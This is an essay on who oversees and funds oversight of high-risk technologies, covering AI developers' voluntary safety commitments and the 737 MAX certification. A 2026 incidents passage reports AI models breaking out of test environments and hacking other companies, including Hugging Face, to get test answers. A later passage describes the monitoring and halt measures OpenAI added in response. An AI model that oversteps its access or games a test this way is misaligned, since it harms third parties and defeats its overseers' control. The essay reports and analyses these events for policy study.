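# Public funding versus private self-regulation in the oversight of high-risk technologies

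## Who can check a dangerous technology, and who can pay for the checking

Oversight of a high-risk technology means setting safety rules, checking whether companies follow them, and acting when they do not. Governments do much of this work for aircraft, nuclear reactors, banks and medicines. Companies and private bodies also do a good deal of it, often under the supervision of a government agency. In advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a handful of companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable models and know far more about them than outsiders do. People now disagree about how far a government can leave these companies to police themselves, and about who should pay for any outside oversight.

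Oversight has four parts. Rule-setting defines what counts as safe enough. For example, a rule might require a developer to test, before release, whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. In an inspection, the overseer directly examines the plant, product or model. In an audit, someone compares the company's own tests, records and claims with a standard. It is a third-party audit if the auditor belongs to neither the company nor the state. Enforcement is the response to a failure, such as a fine, the loss of a licence or an order to stop.

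Oversight can be divided among different bodies, so it helps to ask of any arrangement who checks, who chooses the checker, who pays, and who can punish. Under self-regulation, the companies concerned write the rules, check compliance, or both, and in the purest case the company itself does all four. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a body that an industry's firms fund to make and enforce rules for them, usually under a government agency. One example is FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman favour another design for AI, the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to test developers' systems. The developer would normally choose and pay the IVO, and the state could revoke its licence.

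When a company pays for its own oversight, the pressure on the checker depends on whether the company also chooses the checker. If the company chose its auditor, it can hire a different one the next year, but it cannot withhold a fee it owes its regulator by law, even after a bad report.

### Six ways to pay

| Route | How the money moves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own budget | The company pays its own safety staff | The checkers answer to the people selling the product |
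| Industry dues | Firms pay a body that they fund jointly | Members may prefer a small budget and soft rules |
| Fee to a chosen auditor | The company hires and pays an outside checker | Bad news can cost the auditor a client |
| Pooled fund | Firms pay into a common pot, and someone else assigns and pays the checker | Somebody has to run the pot, and firms may lobby them |
| Compulsory levy or user fee | The law makes companies finance their regulator | Income falls when the industry shrinks |
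| Appropriation | A legislature votes money from the general budget | The legislature can cut it, often every year |

For state regulators, only the last two rows are common. The Academy for Educational Development (2013) counted seven usual mechanisms for funding regulatory commissions. One is appropriation, and the other six are taxes, assessments, licence fees and other charges. The two routes also mix. OECD's *Financial resources*, a chapter built on a 2021 survey of 57 regulators in sectors such as energy, water and transport, found that half lived on fees alone, 28% on the national budget alone, and 22% on both. (Whether a government must first raise the money it appropriates depends on whether it issues its own currency.)

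### Why companies may buy too little safety

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in the activity and are not compensated. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the people who fall ill will not be the developer's customers. A company that weighs only its own costs against its own revenue has no reason to count the harm to those people.

Competition rewards developers for fixing faults that customers notice. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an analysis of insurance for frontier developers, points out that chatbots which invent facts put customers off, so whichever developer fixes the fault wins business. But competition discourages spending on preventing rare catastrophes, because customers can't see that a developer has halved a tiny risk of disaster, while a rival that spent the same money on capability has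 a better product. Start-ups feel this pressure most, because falling behind can put them out of business long before any disaster would. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites press reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. This evidence is suggestive, but a survey of opinion does not measure how large the shortfall is. Buckweitz and Noam (2024), in *Overcoming the Problems of Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, cite a message in which a Microsoft manager told staff that it was "an absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that could be fixed later.

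Buyers could in principle demand safety if they could judge it. In Trout's view, ordinary users can judge a chatbot's everyday reliability fairly well. Business customers have a harder time with systems that are complex, change quickly and are trained on undisclosed data. Buyers who cannot tell which firms are safer rely on the reputation of the whole industry, so a careless firm can benefit from its competitors' care. Safety research has a related problem because one developer pays for it up front and rivals can copy much of what it learns.

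The difficulty remains even when everyone means well. Trout borrows the "unilateralist's curse" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues. When many well-meaning actors each decide alone whether to take a risky step, the outcome depends on whoever is most mistaken. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one releases such a model is about 40%.

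### The judgment-proof problem

Lawsuits are the traditional way to make a company take account of the harm it does to strangers, but they cannot recover more than the company has. The economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, was the first to analyse this limit formally. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full what a court says it owes. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring $100,000 of liability the same as one that would bring $30,000, because they would lose $30,000 either way.

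If a company worth $50 billion sells a product with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, the expected loss to society is $1 billion. Even if the courts would hold the company liable for every dollar, it can lose only the $50 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $50 million, or 5% of society's.

Now suppose that a safety programme costing $200 million would remove the risk entirely. If the company bought it, society would gain a net $800 million, but the company would lose a net $150 million. Managers who correctly weigh the company's own costs and benefits could therefore turn the programme down without being reckless or badly informed.

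Shavell's model puts this in general form. Let *x* be the amount spent on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *ℓ* the harm if one happens, and *y* the company's assets. Society wants the *x* that minimises

*x + p(x)ℓ*

whereas a company that is indifferent to risk as such, and whose assets are smaller than the harm, minimises

*x + p(x)y*.

The company stops spending on care too early. In the example, another $1 million of care is worth buying for society if it lowers the chance of the accident by one in a million, but for the company only if it lowers the chance by one in 50,000. If *y* is small enough, the company takes no care at all. Companies also enter dangerous businesses they ought to stay out of. Shavell's illustration is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

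The leading frontier AI developers are far larger than the $50 billion company in the example. *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the value implied by Anthropic's November 2026 stock-market listing at about $1.5 trillion, and *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that it briefly passed $2 trillion. Both errors disappear when a company's assets exceed the harm it could cause (Shavell, 2005), so the prospect of a $1 trillion accident might give Anthropic a strong incentive to take care. The prospect of a $10 trillion accident would not, since the company would bear at most 15% of the loss, and smaller developers are still in the position of the example company. Deterrence is also easier to achieve than compensation, because a share price mostly reflects expected future profits, and a disaster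 could wipe out that value before any victim collected.

Trout goes further and argues that judgment-proofness is not the main distortion in this industry. The simple model counts only a company's present assets and leaves out future profits and whatever else its leaders care about. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if the law made OpenAI or xAI hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents, and thinks the race for market share matters more. This argument rests on intuition, but it is plausible. It doesn't reduce the need for outside checks, and it weakens the hope that bigger companies will be safer.

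### Why liability after the event cannot close the gap

Courts can apply strict liability, which makes a company pay for any harm it causes, or negligence, which makes it pay only if it took less than due care. Shavell shows that negligence gives a company with few assets a stronger incentive to take care, because meeting the required standard removes its liability altogether. Even so, the company in the example would spend at most $50 million to meet that standard, and if due care cost more, it would save money by taking the risk. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues for private oversight, likewise finds liability reasonably suited to ordinary harms and weakest for governing the development of frontier models.

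Companies tend not to buy enough insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium covers losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. For the person with $30,000, that part is seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover. Compulsory insurance makes the company pay for the whole expected loss, provided that the insurer can see how careful the company is and price accordingly. If the insurer cannot, Shavell finds that compulsory insurance makes companies less careful. For example, a fully covered utility whose insurer cannot observe staff training has less reason to train its staff than an uninsured one with its own assets at risk.

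Companies also cannot buy enough insurance. Trout estimates that one company can get at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, and existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. With that much cover, victims of the $50 billion company could collect 7% of their losses instead of 5%. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposed compulsory insurance and strict liability up to a cap set well above what developers could pay by themselves, on the model of nuclear power. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, which is relevant to both proposals. Restricting entry to companies with large assets would also help, but it would exclude firms that could pay for the expected harm though not for the worst case.

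*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) lists four factors that decide between lawsuits and advance rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits could work badly for a catastrophe involving AI because the company might be unable to pay for the harm and might also escape suit. After an epidemic, for example, it may be impossible to prove which model, if any, gave the crucial help. But the company usually knows more about the risk than the regulator, which favors lawsuits. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) analyzes the choice formally and concludes that neither tool alone reduces risk to the right level and that using both is generally better.

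### The case for self-regulation

That gap in knowledge is the best argument for letting companies do the checking. Hadfield and Freedman note that firms hold much of what a regulator would need to know as proprietary information, and that AI development moves in weeks and months while regulatory institutions take years. A rule-writer who does not understand the system can require the wrong test and miss the danger. Buckweitz and Noam say self-regulation is faster, better informed and more flexible than government, and can reach areas, such as speech, where the state's authority is limited.

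Companies also have a reason to watch one another. The public judges the industry as a whole, so one firm's disaster can lead to lost customers and harsh new laws for all of them. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. A competitor's engineers may be better placed than a civil servant to notice a dangerous shortcut, and more willing to report it if their own business is at risk.

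Self-regulation has worked in the past, but many of its successes concern coordination. Hadfield and Freedman cite the American railways, which agreed on time zones, track gauges and signalling through their own General Time Convention. Once most railways use a gauge, every other railway gains by using it too, so nobody has to enforce the agreement. Safety against rare disasters is different, because each firm gains by letting the others bear the cost. Self-regulation then needs someone who can punish firms that don't comply, and Hadfield and Freedman find little enforcement beyond damage to reputation when AI companies govern themselves. They also warn that voluntary schemes can weaken political support for binding law. Buckweitz and Noam would like to find alternatives to direct regulation, but they are pessimistic about self-regulation because they expect competition and shareholders to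 override any restraint that company leaders sincerely intend. They add that firms that meet to agree on standards can also form a cartel.

### Capture and starvation of public regulators

None of this shows that a public agency would do better. Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees. The classic source is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which Stigler argues that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can coerce, which no company can do, and companies would like to use that power. They usually prefer control over the entry of rivals to a cash subsidy, which newcomers would share. Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

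Industry tends to win because its stakes are concentrated. If a rule costs 100 million people $1 each and brings five companies $20 million each, hardly any of those people will think it worth an afternoon to read the rule, while all five companies will hire lawyers. The companies can also offer politicians campaign money and jobs for party members.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, accept that industries can capture their regulators but doubt Stigler's claim that this happens "as a rule". Stigler found that American states in the 1930s set tighter weight limits for lorries where railway hauls were short, which is where lorries competed most with trains. But states with long hauls may have had fewer people, and heavy lorries do less harm on empty roads. Within a decade or so of Stigler's article, Congress and the agencies had deregulated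 airlines and trucking, and new environmental laws had passed over industry's opposition. Some agencies therefore escape capture, but it remains a risk to design against.

Buckweitz and Noam suspect that some technology leaders who called for AI regulation hoped it would burden new entrants more than established firms. The same suspicion applies to private oversight, because a self-regulatory body that can exclude competitors is at least as attractive to established firms, and the industry already pays for it.

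An agency can also fail because it lacks money. The OECD describes the budget decision as a "pinch-point" at which outsiders can most easily put pressure on a regulator, and 90% of the regulators it surveyed face that decision every year. Regulators funded from the national budget worry that ministers will move their money elsewhere, while those funded by fees worry about a slump in the industry. At 38% of fee-funded bodies, the revenue can go to other purposes, usually the central budget. Under every funding arrangement, most regulators said they had had enough money over the previous five years. Shortages were most common among those with mixed funding, at 41%, but the OECD offers no causal explanation for this correlation. Its later work on sector regulators found little improvement in their independence between 2018 and 2023.

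## AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

In July 2023, when the United States had no AI regulator, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request. They agreed to red-team their models, which means having people attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. They also agreed to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Other commitments were to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, and support research on AI's risks and benefits to society. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

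The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as "an important bridge to government action". Until then, nobody was responsible for enforcing them. Some of the commitments mentioned third-party oversight but did not say who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted.

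At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu, made a stronger promise. They agreed to decide what level of risk would be unacceptable and, according to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. But each company sets its own threshold, so it could keep this promise by choosing one it never expects to reach.

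### How a company safety framework works

A company needs a written policy to keep the Seoul promise. Anthropic had published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. These policies consist mainly of if-then rules. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The company tests each new model for such abilities. For models past the threshold, it promises classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), tighter controls on who can bypass them, and better security against theft of the model's weights.

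The tests often do not show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing does not show that the risk is high, because knowing the biology is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before the trials finish. The company says it has applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases.

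Because the tests are so inconclusive, a lot depends on who makes the decision. At Anthropic, staff write a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who is also an employee, decide whether it is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that elects most of the board, normally see the report after that decision, but they must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges the company to abolish. The index also found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

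Anthropic has good rules for outside reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they see an almost complete report, and they can publish criticism. However, the policy requires such a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it helps to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decides whether a model meets that definition. It also commissions a third-party review about once a year, but this covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its judgments were sound.

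### Scoring companies against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments, such as whether the company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. A company earned a point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

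The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had a way of sharing non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9% in one passage, but its company-by-company results fit the lower figure.) One would expect this pattern if competition mainly rewards the safety work that customers notice.

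Some companies may have scored low only because they disclosed little. A company might guard its weights well but say little about how, because the details would help thieves, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Other scores are too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no images or sound passed automatically. Wang and colleagues did not compare the companies' conduct before and after they signed, so the scores cannot show whether the promises changed anything.

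The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks experts to grade AI companies. For its July 2026 index, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey. The institute converts the grades to a scale from zero for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety framework | Existential safety |
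|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Existential safety here means preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. Two of the seven, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, strongly criticise the industry in statements published with the index. A different panel might well have graded less harshly. The ranking is more convincing than the grades, because Wang and colleagues used a quite different method and also put OpenAI, Anthropic and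 Google in the top three. Both methods reward disclosure, though, so a company that describes its safety work well will score higher than one that does the same work but says little about it.

### How competition weakened the promises

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy guaranteed that the company would stop if a model reached a dangerous threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, regardless of what its rivals did. Version 3.0 withdrew this guarantee. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever happens from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. It says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

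Anthropic's stated reason in the policy is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Its announcement also cited the ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

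A careful AI developer could be right that stopping would make its competitors more dangerous. Suppose it adds half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, while two careless developers add two points each. If the careful one stops, its own half point disappears and the total falls from 4.5 points to 4. Stopping would raise the total only if it made the other two more dangerous by more than half a point combined. Nobody has measured that effect, and the company estimating it has a financial interest in continuing. Every other developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

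Anthropic retained some conditional promises to delay development. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Both promises depend on Anthropic's own assessment of its competitors, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promises apply.

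People also dispute how firm the old guarantee was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the change in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A critic replied in the essay's discussion that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. Both accounts can be true. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and nobody outside the company can veto them.

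Anthropic was not the only company to weaken or drop a pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had done the same. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) says that OpenAI responded to the same competitive pressure by cutting the time it spends on safety tests before release. This is weak evidence because it is a single sentence, without figures, in an argument for an industry-run regulator. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) recounts a more specific case, in which OpenAI publicly promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time but gave it only 1% to 2%. The promise included a number, which is rare, but outsiders still could not check it because they cannot see how a company allocates its computing power.

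### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that, some months earlier, its models had hacked three other companies without anyone noticing, after a contractor mistakenly gave a test environment internet access.

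Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. They support a bill that would license outside verifiers. Anthropic's case supports their argument well, but OpenAI's is less clear, because Hugging Face's security team had also noticed suspicious activity and could have spoken up. If a failure stayed inside a developer's own network, no outside team would see it.

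The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach took place on OpenAI's terms. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not run queries on the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An investigation like this can check parts of the company's account, but it is unlikely to find problems outside the agreed questions.

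### Evidence of restraint

OpenAI's response to the breach is the best evidence that a company will sometimes slow down without being forced to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Besides an embarrassing breach, OpenAI had its own if-then rule to consider, because it had early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might cross the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its safety framework.

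OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Automated detectors now monitor the models' internal activity during training and tests that involve tools, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Andrew Freedman, who had argued that month against letting AI companies grade themselves, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

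These measures did not prevent another lapse. A research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that developers should write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that standard "aspirational" for now.

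The pauses probably cost OpenAI a good deal, and a company that cared only about speed would have had little reason to keep its largest run on hold. But outsiders have almost no way to confirm any of this. They can see when a product comes out, but a late release doesn't show that training stopped. They also can't tell whether the largest run was otherwise ready to start, or how often staff override an alert. OpenAI and Anthropic also go through a voluntary federal review, but its details are not public.

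### A proposed limit on capability

A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, so OpenAI's leaders have proposed that developers stop together. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested common limits that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase.

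Pachocki's main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in fragments called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p(tᵢ)* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

*L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ)*

and its perplexity is *eᴸ* (with natural logarithms). The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. That is a perplexity of 2.7, so on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

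The measure is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose two models both give a certain word a 1-in-16 chance. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 2.8. A model that splits it into two tokens and gives each a 1-in-4 chance has an average loss of 1.4 per token, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference.

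Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised other problems that are harder to fix in a reply on 4 December. Each developer measures loss on its own private code, so the figures come from different tests. Loss is also measured before reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of ability. Kaplan gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A cap on perplexity alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path".

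Kaplan also raised the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies. According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks. Without them, each company would report its own score on a test that nobody else can run, and a company that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a reason to cheat too. A shared test run by an outside body would make the limit much easier to trust, but someone would have to fund that body and give it access.

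### What California's SB 53 made compulsory

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and turned part of this voluntary system into law. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but that is less than a millionth of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion.

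Under SB 53, the developer still writes its own framework. It chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards, and it can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) likewise says its legal framework applies "relevant parts" of its voluntary one, which includes practices that go beyond the law. The state cannot use SB 53 to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

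The law also has limited reach inside the companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53 and the European Union's rules, covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing and, as Goyal and colleagues explain, did not trigger a compulsory report, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A serious warning sign can therefore go unreported if nobody is hurt.

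SB 53 does not require an independent audit, although bills elsewhere would. If a developer ran its tests badly or skipped a safeguard, the attorney general would probably learn of it only from the developer or from an employee who reported it. The law protects such employees from retaliation.

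## Boeing's 737 MAX and the delegation of safety checks to the manufacturer

Unlike an AI developer covered by SB 53, which can release a model without anyone's permission, an American aircraft maker cannot deliver an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. Each finished aircraft also needs its own certificate before it carries passengers. But the FAA delegates much of this work to manufacturers' employees, who apply its rules and make findings in its name. The manufacturer selects and pays these authorised representatives. They did most of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two of these jets crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

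### Why the FAA delegates

American regulators relied on private delegates even before Congress created the FAA in 1958. For decades they appointed individual engineers at manufacturers. A 2005 rule let the FAA authorise whole organisations instead, under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. Each company then picked the members of its own ODA unit. Boeing's unit dates from 2009.

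Delegation saves the government salaries and gives it the help of people who know the aircraft well. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office could assign only two technical staff to each Boeing airliner programme, and its engineers had to approve the items the FAA had kept for itself as well as audit those it had delegated.

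The FAA at first let Boeing approve about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans, which set out how a manufacturer will show that part of an aircraft meets the rules. By 2016, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, Boeing's share had reached 87%, including the plans that covered new flight-control software called MCAS.

### How MCAS became more powerful

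The MAX updated a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose without any command from the pilots. The MAX had two sensors on the fuselage that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

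Boeing had a financial reason to make its new MCAS software look unimportant. It had agreed to cut the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and an option on 191 more, so the contract put between $200 million and nearly $400 million at stake. The figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed, and the committee found no evidence that the FAA heard about the decision.

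By then Boeing had a worrying test result. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to this kind of fault within four seconds.

Boeing first designed MCAS to work only in tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that worked in those conditions too. The new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, up from 0.6, and could then activate again. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds would have about 1.1 degrees to correct, and one who took 10 seconds would have the full 2.5.

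Boeing classed a wrongful activation as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic". A hazardous failure may occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. In working out whether MCAS met this limit, Boeing also counted the chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres, which it put at 1 in 1,000. If *p* is the probability that the system itself fails, the requirement becomes

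*p* × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷, or *p* ≤ 10⁻⁴.

The system could therefore fail a thousand times as often as the limit suggests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that this approach is not standard in the industry. A catastrophic rating would have been much harder to satisfy, because FAA guidance does not allow designs in which a single fault can cause a catastrophe. The lower rating made sense only if pilots reacted in time, and Boeing's own simulator test had given it reason to doubt that they would. Boeing also did not repeat its failure analysis after making MCAS more powerful.

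Some Boeing engineers raised concerns about MCAS. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger it. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative again raised the problem of faulty sensor readings, and another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that it probably was not, although a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Boeing's chief project engineer on the MAX later told the House committee that he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

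### What the FAA knew

Hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who did so did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The FAA's test pilots flew the new version of MCAS in 2016, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft were unaware of the change, and Boeing filed no documents describing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Boeing did mention MCAS in briefings to FAA staff, but played down its significance. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA relied on the manufacturer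 to say which changes to an older model were significant, and did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had not identified it as one of them.

Boeing spread its description of MCAS over several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the previous 737. It gave the FAA only a summary of its hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA originally kept the approval of MCAS for itself but handed the final decision to Boeing late in the process.

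### The two crashes

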